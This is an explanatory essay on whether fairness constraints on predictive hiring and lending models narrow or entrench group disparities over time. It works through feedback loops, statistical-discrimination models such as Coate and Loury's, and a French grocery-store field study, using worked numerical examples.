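# Do fairness constraints on predictive systems remove group disparities or entrench them?

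## How can a fairness constraint change the people it is applied to?

Employers, lenders and colleges often choose whom to accept using a predictor, a statistical model trained on past cases that uses an applicant's record to score how likely they are to succeed. If the model's decisions favour one social group over another, the law or the institution may add a fairness constraint, which requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal across groups. Most research on these constraints has tested them on a fixed set of data. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call this static fairness and object that it considers only one point in time and ignores the later effects of the decisions. People train for jobs they think they can get, they gain or lose by being hired, and some stop applying after a refusal. The next version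 of the model is then trained on data that reflects these changes. A constraint that equalizes this year's decisions can therefore make the groups' qualifications either more or less alike ten years later.

### Four criteria on one table

In a simple example, an employer receives applications every year from two groups, A and B. Its predictor scores each applicant, and the employer accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. At the end of each year, the employer retrains the predictor on that year's records. An applicant is qualified if they would do the job well once hired. A group's qualification rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified, and its selection rate is the share the employer accepts.

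The counts below are invented. In the first two columns both groups face the same standard. In the last, the employer has lowered B's standard until it accepts as many people from B as from A. (A profit-seeking employer would normally raise A's standard a little at the same time; moving only B's keeps the sums simple.)

| | Group A | Group B, same standard | Group B, lower standard |
|---|---|---|---|
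| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified and accepted | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All accepted | 56 | 44 | 56 |

Under the common standard, 80% of qualified people get in (the true positive rate) and 20% of unqualified people get in (the false positive rate). These rates are the same in A and B, so the score is equally informative about the two groups. The groups differ only in how many of their members are qualified.

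Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. The common standard violates it by selecting 56% of group A and 44% of group B, while the lower standard for B satisfies it. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in either group. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The common standard meets both of these criteria. The lower standard for B violates both because it admits 90% of B's qualified applicants and 33% of its unqualified ones, and both rates are higher than A's.

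Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for demographic parity, which they thought seriously flawed. Demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever qualification rates differ between groups. Here, a perfect predictor would accept 60 people from A and 40 from B, which violates parity. Parity also doesn't require the places to go to qualified people. An employer with no useful data on group B could fill B's 56 places by lottery, accepting about 22 qualified people and 34 unqualified ones, and still comply.

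Predictive parity looks at the people who got in and requires that they succeed at the same rate in every group. (Some authors, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, require the same equality among rejected people.) Under the common standard 48 of A's 56 hires do well, or 86%, but only 32 of B's 44, or 73%. This failure is a matter of arithmetic. Write *p* for a group's qualification rate and *v* for the share of its accepted members who succeed. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out that

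false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × true positive rate.

If *v* and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. To raise the qualified share of B's hires to 86% without turning away more of B's qualified applicants, the employer would have to cut B's false positive rate from 20% to about 9%. Chouldechova's own example was a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity could not also have had equal error rates. The conflict disappears once the groups have the same qualification rate, so it is worth asking what changes that rate.

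### How decisions come back as data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the feedback loops in 24 papers by where a decision re-enters the process that produced it. Four channels matter for the employer.

One is investment, the costly effort by which a person becomes qualified. In the model of Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, people decide whether to invest before they apply. Acceptance is worth *w* to them, and they get it with a probability equal to the true positive rate if they have qualified and to the false positive rate if they have not. Investing pays when

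*w* × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost of qualifying.

The left-hand side is the return to qualifying. If the job is worth $50,000, the common standard gives members of both groups a return of $30,000. The lower standard for B reduces B's return to about $28,300, because it raises an unqualified applicant's chances more than a qualified applicant's. The return is zero under the lottery. But if the original standard were so high that hardly anyone from B got in, qualified or not, lowering it would raise the return.

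Acceptance also changes a person's later prospects directly. A new employee gains experience that strengthens their next job application. A loan can raise or lower a borrower's credit score, depending on whether they repay it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* to show that a constraint that gives a group more loans can lower the group's average score.

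The employer observes only how its hires perform. It would never find out that it turned away 12 qualified people from A and 8 from B, so it could not fill in the table above from its own records. This problem is called selective labels, and it can hide unfairness completely. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that an equal-opportunity test that uses only accepted people is always satisfied, because everyone in the sample was accepted.

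Finally, a constraint can affect who leaves the applicant pool. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) modelled a group's size next year as its size this year times the share who stay, plus newcomers. Suppose that half of all rejected applicants never apply again. The common standard, which satisfies equal opportunity, then causes 22 people from A and 28 from B to leave each year. Zhang and colleagues proved that if a group gets worse decisions as its share of the pool shrinks, that share will keep shrinking once it starts, and that demographic parity and equal opportunity do not in general prevent this. A constraint protects a group's representation only if it equalizes whatever makes people leave. In this example, people leave because they are rejected, so demographic parity would keep the losses equal and equal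 opportunity would not.

### Equal in what?

"Disparity" can mean three different gaps. A gap in decisions is a difference in selection rates or error rates, and all four criteria above concern decisions. A gap in qualifications is a difference in qualification rates, which is 20 percentage points in the table. Recent work on long-term fairness often targets this gap or a similar one; for example, *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines fairness as a limit on the difference between the groups' mean scores. A gap in welfare is a difference in how well off people end up, counting the value of the job and the cost of qualifying for it. Two groups with the same qualification rate are still unequal in welfare if one pays twice as much for training.

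The same policy can narrow one gap and widen another. Lowering B's standard eliminates the gap in selection rates, but it also reduces B's return to qualifying. If 3 in every 100 members of B have training costs between the old return and the new one, those 3 no longer train, B's qualification rate falls from 40% to 37%, and the gap in qualifications grows from 20 points to 23. Members of B are still better off on the whole, because both the qualified and the unqualified have a better chance of a job. This assumes that being hired and failing does no lasting harm, which is plausible for some jobs and false for most loans. Two people who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether the policy worked, if one cares about welfare this year and the other cares about qualifications in ten years.

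Statistical criteria do not settle such a disagreement. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, argue that how these criteria relate to people's welfare depends on what those people want, which is not always accuracy. For example, a college applicant whom an accurate model would reject would prefer to be admitted by mistake.

The employer's own results are also not a reliable measure of how applicants fare. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) find conditions under which a fairer policy eventually gives the institution better results than a policy that looked better on the original data. But they also show that when the institution judges a policy by its wrong decisions, the improvement can come from applicants becoming less qualified, because rejecting a clearly unqualified applicant is less often a mistake than rejecting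 a borderline one.

### Equilibrium and stability

To follow any of these gaps over time one needs a rule that takes this year's qualification rate to next year's. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, use this one, where *q* is a group's qualification rate:

next year's *q* = (share of the unqualified who become qualified) × (1 − *q*) + (share of the qualified who stay so) × *q*.

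An equilibrium is a value of *q* that stays the same from year to year. If 10% of unqualified people qualify each year and 80% of qualified people remain so, the only equilibrium is one third, and a group that starts anywhere else moves towards it. In general, though, these two percentages depend on the employer's standard, which depends on how many qualified people the employer expects to find. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same constraint can narrow the gap in qualifications in one setting and widen it in another, depending on how acceptance affects people and how the groups' scores differ.

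When the shares depend on *q*, there may be several equilibria. Suppose that an employer who finds few qualified people in a group trusts that group's good scores less, which discourages its members from investing. Suppose also that the combined effect multiplies the qualified share's distance from 50% by 1.5 each year, within a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 80%. A group at exactly 50% stays there. A group at 48% falls to 47%, then 45.5%, and reaches the floor in the seventh year, while a group at 52% reaches the ceiling just as fast. So 20%, 50% and 80% are all equilibria, but only 20% and 80% are stable, meaning that the group returns to them after a small disturbance. Two groups that follow the same rule can therefore settle 60 points apart only because they started at different levels. The employer's low opinion of one group is then a self-confirming stereotype, a belief that is true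 only because the employer acts on it.

Equal performance across groups can be unstable. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a classifier that lost users in proportion to its errors. It began with two groups of equal size and served both about equally well. By chance, one group became slightly smaller. Retraining then favoured the larger group, so more of the smaller group left, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

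Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the general study of models that change the data they predict in *Performative Prediction*. They called a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) keeps that definition and distinguishes stability from performative optimality. The performatively optimal model is the one with the smallest error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces.

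Stability also determines whether equality outlasts the constraint that produced it. While a constraint is in force, it alters the yearly rule, and the groups may settle at an equilibrium that exists only under the altered rule. When the constraint ends, the old rule applies again from the groups' new positions. In the example with three equilibria, if a constraint lifts a group from 20% to 45% and then lapses, the group returns to 20% within five years. If the constraint lifts it to 55% instead, the group continues to 80% unaided. An auditor who checked only selection rates while the constraint was in force could find them equal in both cases. Where the yearly rule has a single stable equilibrium, like the one at one third above, a temporary constraint has no lasting effect, however long it runs, unless it changes part of the rule itself, such as the cost of training.

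## How can a belief about a group make itself true?

The example with equilibria at 20%, 50% and 80% assumed that an employer's low opinion of a group discourages its members from investing. Since the early 1970s, economists have tried to derive that effect from the choices of employers and workers. They study statistical discrimination, in which an employer, even one who dislikes no one, uses a person's group as evidence about something the employer cannot observe, such as skill. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the field to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, whom later authors often cite together although the two explained group inequality differently.

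### Phelps and Arrow

In Phelps's model of 1972, an employer sees a test score that equals an applicant's true skill plus a random error. Its best estimate of the skill is a weighted average of the score and the average for the applicant's group:

estimated skill = *k* × score + (1 − *k*) × group average.

The weight *k* is the variance of skill divided by the variance of scores, so it falls as the test gets noisier. Two applicants with the same score can get different estimates because their groups have different averages, or because the test is noisier for one group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, pointed out that Phelps mostly assumed a lower average for Black workers. They found this assumption disconcerting in a theory meant to explain unequal pay for equal ability. They thought it more plausible that the test was noisier for Black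 workers, and mentioned evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

Suppose that skill averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. Then *k* is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. A score of 70 leads to an estimate of 66 for someone from A and 60 for someone from B, while a score of 30 leads to estimates of 34 and 40. High scorers in B get lower estimates than people in A with the same score, and low scorers get higher ones, but the average estimate is the same in both groups. If pay follows the estimates, B as a whole earns what it produces, so Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination against the group. But the noisier test puts B at a clear disadvantage when places are scarce. If skills and errors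 follow a normal distribution, an employer that accepts only people with an estimate above 65 takes 4.7% of A and 1.7% of B.

Noise can also reduce investment. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz in which the amount a person invests is proportional to *k*. Members of B would then invest five-eighths as much as members of A.

In all these models the groups differ before any employer judges them. Arrow, in *The Theory of Discrimination* (working paper 1971, published 1973), instead assumed that the groups had the same costs of acquiring a skill. Suppose a skilled worker adds $100 a day to a firm's output, unskilled jobs pay $30, and it costs $20 to find out whether someone is skilled. Competition pushes up the skilled wage until firms only just cover their testing costs. If 80% of a group is skilled, a firm spends $25 on tests for each skilled worker it finds and can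 pay that worker $75. If 40% is skilled, the firm spends $50 and can pay $50. The reward for acquiring the skill is $45 a day in the first group and $20 in the second. If 80% of the people in each group could acquire it for less than $45 a day and 40% for less than $20, each group's share of skilled workers stays the same.

Aigner and Cain doubted that employers could keep underestimating a group, since competitors who judged the group more accurately would take their business. This objection applies to false beliefs, but the employers in Arrow's model have true ones. A firm that ignored the difference in skill between the groups and paid $75 to skilled workers from the less skilled group would lose $25 on each.

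Fang and Moro notice a gap in the model. An unskilled worker who takes the test will fail it and earn nothing, so unskilled workers would do better to take the unskilled job. The firm would then have no need to test anyone.

### Two curves that can cross more than once

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, reworked Arrow's argument so that everyone in the better job earns the same, but the groups differ in their chances of getting it. They reasoned that unequal pay for the same work is flagrantly illegal and fairly easy to detect, while unequal access to good jobs is harder to see.

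Each person in the model has a cost of qualifying, and costs have the same distribution in A and B. People decide whether to qualify and are then matched at random with one of many identical employers. The employer sees their group and a noisy signal of whether they have qualified. The signal could come from a test, an interview or a trial period, and it is equally informative about both groups. The employer gains from accepting a qualified person and loses from accepting an unqualified one.

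To set its standard, the employer combines the signal with its belief about the group. Let *q* be the share of the group that it believes to be qualified. By Bayes' rule, it should accept an applicant when

(gain ÷ loss) × *q*/(1 − *q*) × likelihood ratio ≥ 1,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the applicant's signal is among qualified people than among unqualified people. Suppose that the gain and the loss are equal. If the employer believes that 60% of A is qualified, it accepts anyone whose signal is at least two-thirds as common among the qualified as among the unqualified. If it believes that only 20% of B is qualified, it wants a signal that is four times as common among the qualified. A lower belief thus leads to a higher standard.

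As before, people invest if their cost is below the return to qualifying. The return is zero when the standard is so low that everyone gets in or so high that nobody does. It is highest when the standard is set at the signal that is equally common among the qualified and the unqualified. The share of people who qualify therefore increases and then decreases as the standard rises.

The employer's belief determines its standard, the standard determines how many people invest, and in equilibrium that number has to match the belief. Coate and Loury graphed this with the standard on the horizontal axis and the qualified share on the vertical axis. The employer's curve slopes down and the applicants' curve is a hump, and every point where they cross is a self-confirming belief. Under Coate and Loury's assumptions, both ends of the hump lie below the employer's curve, so if the hump rises above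 that curve anywhere, the two cross at least twice. The belief that nobody in a group is qualified is also self-confirming, because an employer who holds it accepts nobody, which leaves people with no reason to invest.

Some of these crossings are unstable. Suppose employers overestimate the qualified share of a group by one percentage point and lower the group's standard a little. If the share who qualify then changes by less than a point, next year's estimate will be closer to the truth and the error will eventually disappear. If the share rises by more than a point, the error grows and the group moves away from the crossing. On the graph, a crossing is stable when the employer's curve is steeper there than the applicants' curve. Coate and Loury considered an unstable crossing an unlikely basis for lasting discrimination, since employers are bound to make small errors. Their general assumptions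 guarantee that the belief that nobody in the group qualifies is stable, but two stable crossings above zero require further conditions.

### A test with three results

Coate and Loury's simplest example meets those conditions. A test has three possible results: pass, fail and unclear. Only qualified people pass and only unqualified people fail, so the employer has to decide only about unclear results, which 30% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people get. The employer gains 2 units from each qualified person it accepts and loses 3 from each unqualified one. Suppose acceptance is worth 0.7 to an applicant and the costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A return of 0.49 then leads 49% of people to invest.

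| | Employer rejects unclear results | Employer accepts unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% |
| Return to qualifying | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Qualification rate | 49% | 56% |
| Selection rate | 34.3% | 64.8% |

The employer should accept applicants with unclear results if it believes that more than half of their group is qualified. If exactly 50 out of 100 applicants are qualified, 15 qualified and 10 unqualified people get an unclear result, and accepting all 25 gains 30 units and loses 30. If 49 are qualified, accepting those with unclear results loses 1.2 units on balance. If 56 are qualified, it gains 7.2. Employers who believe that 49% of B and 56% of A are qualified will therefore reject unclear results from B, accept them from A, and find that both beliefs were correct.

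The groups differ by 7 points in qualifications but by more than 30 points in selection rates, because a small difference in the employer's belief determines whether applicants with unclear results are selected. The employer also earns less from group B, 68.6 units per 100 applicants compared with 85.6 from group A. People in B who would never invest lose too, since in A they would have had a 20% chance of being selected. Coate and Loury showed that in their model, whenever several beliefs about a group would be self-confirming, both workers and employers are better off with the highest.

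With this test, identical groups can keep different qualification rates only when acceptance is worth between 0.625 and about 0.714. If acceptance were worth 0.75, then 52.5% of B would qualify even while employers rejected its unclear results. Employers would discover that they had been too pessimistic and change their policy. If acceptance were worth 0.6, only 48% would qualify even under the more generous policy, so employers would end up rejecting unclear results from both groups.

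### Why no employer can end it alone

Suppose one small employer understands this and starts to accept unclear results from group B. It loses 1.2 units per 100 applicants and hardly changes B's qualification rate, because people in B decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet, and one employer among many has little effect on their chances. If all employers did the same, B's qualification rate would rise to 56%, and each employer would earn 17 units more per 100 applicants from B than before.

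With these numbers, though, not all employers would have to change together. If a share *m* of them accepts B's unclear results, the return to qualifying in B is 0.49 + 0.07*m*. Once *m* is above one-seventh, more than half of B qualifies, and the remaining employers make money by accepting unclear results too. The required share is this small because 49% of B qualifies in the low equilibrium, just below the 50% cut-off. If acceptance were worth 0.65, about 69% of employers would have to change together.

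Coate and Loury observed that an employer large enough for its promotion policy to affect whether its workers invest in skills would try out different standards, provided it understood that effect. They left open whether competition would weaken the stereotype if employers began with different beliefs and workers could choose where to apply.

In their model, A would lose nothing if B reached the higher equilibrium, and Fang and Moro remark that the two groups could live on separate islands. Moro and Norman (2004) linked the groups by letting competition set wages in firms that need both skilled and simple work. The more people in A who qualify, the less another qualified worker is worth, which weakens B's reason to invest. A, the dominant group, then gains from discrimination. In some equilibria, B could not catch up just by investing as much as A does, because wages would no longer support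 that much investment by both groups.

### A retrained model in the employer's place

Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, replaced Coate and Loury's signal with the score of a classifier that the employer trains on past applicants' performance. They got the same pair of curves, which can again cross several times. The group's qualification rate still determines how the employer should read a given score, but the employer can now estimate that rate from data.

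In the three-result test, 66% of people from A with an unclear result are qualified, compared with 59% of those from B. A predictor that uses group membership, or other data that reveal it, will learn these two figures from accurate records. If the employer sets a single cut-off for everyone's predicted chance of success at its break-even point of 60%, it accepts people with unclear results from A and rejects those from B. This can happen without anyone at the firm having an opinion about group B, and an auditor who compared the predictions with people's actual qualifications would find them correct.

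Retraining does not help, because B's qualification rate stays at 49% as long as employers reject B's unclear results, and next year's data produce the same predictions. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. The model that employers would have if B's qualification rate were 56% is also performatively stable, and it would earn them more.

The argument requires the employer to be able to learn B's true qualification rate, which is difficult with selective labels. An employer that hires only members of B who pass the test will see all of them succeed and have no outcomes for those with unclear results. It could still calculate the rate from the 34.3% of B who pass if it knew from group A that 70% of qualified people pass.

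### Evidence from French grocery stores

Comparing employers is a poor way to test for a self-confirming belief, because those with a low opinion of a group may have met weaker workers from it. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, instead compared the same workers on different days. They studied new cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. Software set the cashiers' shifts without considering their preferences, so they were assigned to managers almost at random. The data cover 204 cashiers and 4,371 working days. The researchers counted cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names, 28% of the total, as minority workers.

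An Implicit Association Test measured the managers' bias. It compares how quickly a person sorts words when North African names go on the same side of the screen as words for bad employees with how quickly they sort when French names go there instead. By the usual thresholds, two-thirds of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against minority workers.

When the software scheduled minority cashiers under a manager whose bias was one standard deviation higher, their absence rate rose by about 1 percentage point relative to that of other cashiers, a large change given that cashiers missed only 1.6% of their shifts on average. On days they came in, minority cashiers worked about 3.3 minutes less, scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. The effects on speed are small, about 1.5% of the average scanning rate and 4% of the average time between customers.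 They are probably underestimates, because a person's results on this kind of bias test vary a good deal from one sitting to the next.

Over all days, minority cashiers performed about as well as the others. Under unbiased managers, they served an estimated 9% more customers, although this comparison uses only about a tenth of the days. Glover and colleagues think the chain held minority applicants to a higher standard when hiring. Biased managers made minority workers less productive than others with the same record, so a chain that wanted equal results from its hires had to choose stronger minority applicants. If so, the chain's lower expectation of minority applicants was correct because its own managers made them less productive once hired. The researchers could not fully rule out that the chain simply preferred not to hire minorities.

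A telephone survey of former cashiers, which half of them answered, gives some idea of how the managers did this. Minority cashiers said that biased managers assigned them less cleaning, the least pleasant task, and they were slightly less likely to remember these managers at all. They did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort.

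The managers took the bias test an average of 17 months after the shifts, so earlier trouble with minority workers could have caused some of the bias. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because minority cashiers did not report disliking these managers. A more important limit is that the study measures effort on the job, while Coate and Loury's argument is about investment before it. Any skills a cashier had failed to acquire because of biased managers would be missing on every shift, including those under unbiased managers, so comparing days could not detect the loss.

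## When does an equal-selection rule end a stereotype, and when does it deepen it?

In the three-result test, every employer would earn more if they all accepted group B applicants with unclear results, but none gains by doing so alone. A government could make them all change at once. The most direct way would be to order employers to treat applicants with the same result alike, which would give both groups the same reason to invest. Coate and Loury set this option aside because a regulator would have to see everything employers know about each applicant. They studied demographic parity instead, which requires every employer to select the same share of each group. A regulator can enforce this rule by counting, and employers comply in whatever way costs them least.

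An employer who holds the same belief about both groups sets the same standard for both, which automatically satisfies the equal-selection rule. Whether the rule ends a stereotype depends on whether unequal beliefs can also persist under it.

### A condition that guarantees success

When employers raise the standard for a group, they shut some people out and also change how many people invest in becoming qualified. If the standard is already strict, raising it discourages investment, so both effects reduce the share of the group that employers select. If it is lenient, raising it encourages investment, and the extra qualified applicants can outnumber the people shut out.

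Coate and Loury proved that the rule leaves employers with equal beliefs about both groups if the share selected always falls as the standard rises, once people have adjusted their investment. The groups have the same investment costs and take the same test, so the share selected from each group depends only on the standard it faces. Equal selection rates therefore require equal standards. The same share of each group then invests, and employers with accurate beliefs must believe the same about both. Repealing the rule at that point would change nothing. However, Coate and Loury warn that the groups could become equal at a low level, with employers' opinion of A falling instead of their opinion of B rising.

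The condition is hard to check directly, so the paper offers a rule of thumb. The equal-selection rule will end the stereotype if the score reveals little about who has invested, or if the average person would find training a poor investment even under the standard that rewards it most. When training costs are spread evenly upwards from zero, it is enough for the lowest possible score to be less than twice as common among unqualified people as among qualified people, or for the highest possible return to qualifying to be below the average cost. If costs follow an exponential distribution, with many low costs and a long tail of high ones, the factor of two becomes about 8.4.

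The three-result test meets neither condition. Qualified people never fail it, and the highest return, 0.56, exceeds the average cost of 0.5. Suppose instead that acceptance were worth only 0.6, and that employers gained 4 units from a qualified hire and lost 5 on an unqualified one. Employers could still hold a stereotype, with 42% of B and 48% of A qualified. But this stereotype could not persist under an equal-selection rule, because the highest return would be 0.48, below the average cost.

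### How the rule can lower qualifications

In the original example, acceptance is worth 0.7 and employers gain 2 units or lose 3. Employers accept unclear results from A and reject them from B, so 56% of A and 49% of B qualify. We also assume that A makes up 95% of applicants. The rule requires employers to close the gap between A's selection rate of 64.8% and B's rate of 34.3%.

Accepting everyone from B with an unclear result raises B's acceptance rate to 59.2% and loses the employer almost nothing. To close the remaining gap of 5.6 points, the employer can either reject people from A with unclear results or accept people from B who failed. Accepting someone from B who failed loses 3 units, while rejecting someone from A with an unclear result loses only 0.28 units on average. But A has 19 times as many applicants, so accepting one person from B narrows the gap as much as rejecting 19 from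 A, which would lose 5.3 units. The employer therefore accepts 13.7% of the people in B who failed, a practice Coate and Loury call patronizing.

An unqualified member of B now has a 31% chance of the job, and a qualified one is certain to get it. The return to qualifying is 0.7 × 0.69, or about 0.483, so 48.3% of B qualifies the next year. With fewer qualified applicants in B, the employer has to accept more people who failed, which lowers the return again. The return in B is always 0.56 times the share of failing applicants whom employers still reject, and that share is 0.44/(1 − current rate). This gives

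next year's rate = 0.56 × 0.44 / (1 − current rate).

B's qualification rate falls from 49% to 46.1% over the first five years, reaches 44.7% after ten, and settles at 44%. At that point, employers accept 21.4% of the people in B who fail, and the selection rate is 64.8% in both groups. A's qualification rate stays at 56% because nothing has changed for A.

This is a patronizing equilibrium, in which selection rates are equal only because one group faces a lower standard, and the lower standard keeps that group's qualification rate down. The formula has a second fixed point at 56%, where B would have caught up, but it is unstable. If 55% of B were qualified one year, 54.8% would be qualified the next, and the rate would keep falling.

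Two different standards can produce the same selection rate here because the success condition does not hold. If employers accepted 10% of a group's failing applicants instead of none, the group's qualification rate would drop from 56% to 50.4%, and its selection rate would drop from 64.8% to 64.3% even though the standard is easier.

The rule has closed the gap in selection rates, and every member of B now has a better chance of being hired. But it has widened the gap in qualifications from 7 points to 12, and the employers' records also look worse for B. Before the rule, everyone they hired from B was qualified. Now 68% are, compared with 86% of the people hired from A.

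### Why the size of the majority matters

B's qualification rate falls much more steeply when the job is worth more and employers lose more from a bad hire. Suppose acceptance is worth 0.9, and employers gain 1 unit from a qualified hire and lose 3 from an unqualified one. Before the rule, 63% of B and 72% of A qualify. Under the rule, B's rate drops to 54.5% in the first year, falls below 30% by the fifth, and settles at 28%. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the test is less accurate.

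| | Original case | Harsher case | Less accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of acceptance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Employer's gain and loss | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Qualified people with unclear results | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| A's qualification rate | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| B's qualification rate before the rule | 49% | 63% | 27% |
| B's qualification rate under the rule | 44% | 28% | 28% |
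| Share of B's failing applicants accepted | 21.4% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Selection rate in both groups | 64.8% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Majority needed for this outcome | above 91.4% | above 94.4% | above 66.7% |

The last row shows when employers lose less by accepting applicants from B who failed the test than by turning away applicants from A with unclear results. If A made up 80% of applicants in the original case, accepting one person from B would narrow the gap as much as turning away four from A, and employers would lose only 1.1 units by turning away those four. They would accept everyone in B with unclear results, reject everyone in B who failed, and turn away about a fifth of the people in A with unclear results. The next year, 56% of B and 54.5% of A would qualify. B would be slightly ahead, so employers would make a smaller correction in the other direction, and within a few years about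 56% of each group would qualify. With the same rule, test and training costs, the stereotype ends when B is a fifth of the applicants and deepens when B is a twentieth.

The threshold can be below 90%. With the less accurate test, a majority of just over two-thirds is enough to make employers patronize B, because 90% of the people in A with unclear results are qualified and employers lose a lot by turning them away.

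These cases all use a test with three possible results. For smoothly varying scores, Coate and Loury proved that if raising the standard ever increases the share selected, then for some payoffs a patronizing equilibrium exists whenever the majority is large enough. The theorem shows only that such equilibria exist; the claim that a group will drift into one comes from the three-result example.

Coate and Loury's assumption that the law stops employers from refusing to deal with B is also less realistic in the harsher case, where employers lose 121 units on every 100 applicants from B and earn 55 on every 100 from A. A real employer facing such losses would have a strong reason to discourage people in B from applying, and a rule about selection rates does not prevent that.

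### Repeal, and a smaller target

If the government repeals the rule once B has reached 44%, employers see that B is below the 50% cut-off and go back to rejecting B's unclear results. A year later, 49% of B qualifies and employers select 34.3%, the same as before the rule. To keep B's selection rate at 64.8%, the government would have to keep the rule forever.

A weaker rule would have worked better. Suppose the government requires employers to select only 40% of B. They accept about a quarter of B's unclear results and none of its fails. That raises the return to qualifying to 0.506, so 50.6% of B qualifies, and the next year employers choose to accept all of B's unclear results. The share of B that qualifies then rises to 56%, and the government can drop the rule. In the harsher case, a target of 60% has the same effect. Full equality fails in these examples because it forces employers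 to accept some fails as well as the unclear results, and accepting fails reduces the return to qualifying. According to Fang and Moro, another 1993 paper by the same two economists, on employers who are also prejudiced, found that gradually rising targets may remove disparities more reliably than immediate equality.

Coate and Loury point out that even a patronizing rule may raise employers' opinion of B enough for the groups to converge after the rule is repealed. For example, suppose that in the original case half of qualified people get unclear results, and employers gain 3 units or lose 5. The cut-off is then 40%, and B starts at 35%. The rule moves B towards 44%, so B passes the cut-off in the third year. If the government then repeals the rule, B goes on to 56%.

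### When the groups start with different costs

So far, qualifying has been equally hard for both groups. If B has worse schools, its members may find it harder, and employers who expect less of B are then responding to a real disadvantage. Coate and Loury asked what would happen in this situation under a modest preference, one that narrows the gap in selection rates without closing it. Employers respond by lowering B's standard and raising A's a little. The effect depends on whether the standards are more lenient or stricter than the one that gives the highest return to qualifying. If both are more lenient, the preference lowers B's return and raises A's, so the gap in qualifications widens. If both are stricter, the gap narrows.

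Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, employers gain as much from a qualified hire as they lose on an unqualified one, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from zero to a maximum. At a standard of *s*, a qualified person is accepted with probability 1 − *s*² and an unqualified one with probability (1 − *s*)². If acceptance is worth 1, the return to qualifying is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is highest at *s* = 0.5.

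| | Lenient standards | Strict standards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost of qualifying (A, B) | 0.7, 0.9 | 1.2, 1.4 |
| Standards without the preference (A, B) | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Standards with the preference (A, B) | 0.36, 0.40 | 0.61, 0.65 |
| Qualification rates without it (A, B) | 65%, 55% | 40%, 30% |
| Qualification rates with it (A, B) | 65.8%, 53.3% | 39.7%, 32.5% |
| Change in the selection gap | 14.4 to 9.7 points | 13.6 to 7.0 points |

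The qualification gap grows from 10 points to 12.5 in the first column and shrinks to about 7 in the second. So a modest preference is more promising where standards are so high that training often goes unrewarded.

When groups' test scores already differ, a college that ignores group membership can still give people reason to think less of the students it admits from the lower-scoring group. *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* (Krishnamurthy and Edlin, 2014) shows this, contrary to some critics of affirmative action, who infer that ignoring group membership would remove that reason. In the paper's sample of scores on the ACT, an American college entrance test, white students averaged 21.8 and Black students 17.1. If a college admitted everyone who scored at least 20, the white students it admitted would still average 1.9 points more than the Black students.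 To remove the difference, it would have to set a higher standard for Black students. The analysis leaves out any effect of admission policy on how hard students study.

### When nobody is being selected

Coate and Loury generally preferred bonuses for workers from B who win good jobs to a rule imposed on employers, except in the equilibrium where employers believe that nobody in B is qualified. If employers hire nobody from B, even a large bonus gives workers in B no reason to train. Paying employers to hire from B does not help either. If the payment is smaller than the loss on an unqualified worker, they still hire nobody from B, and if it is larger, they want to hire everyone from B, so training makes no difference. Coate and Loury concluded that a mandate seemed to be the only way to make progress.

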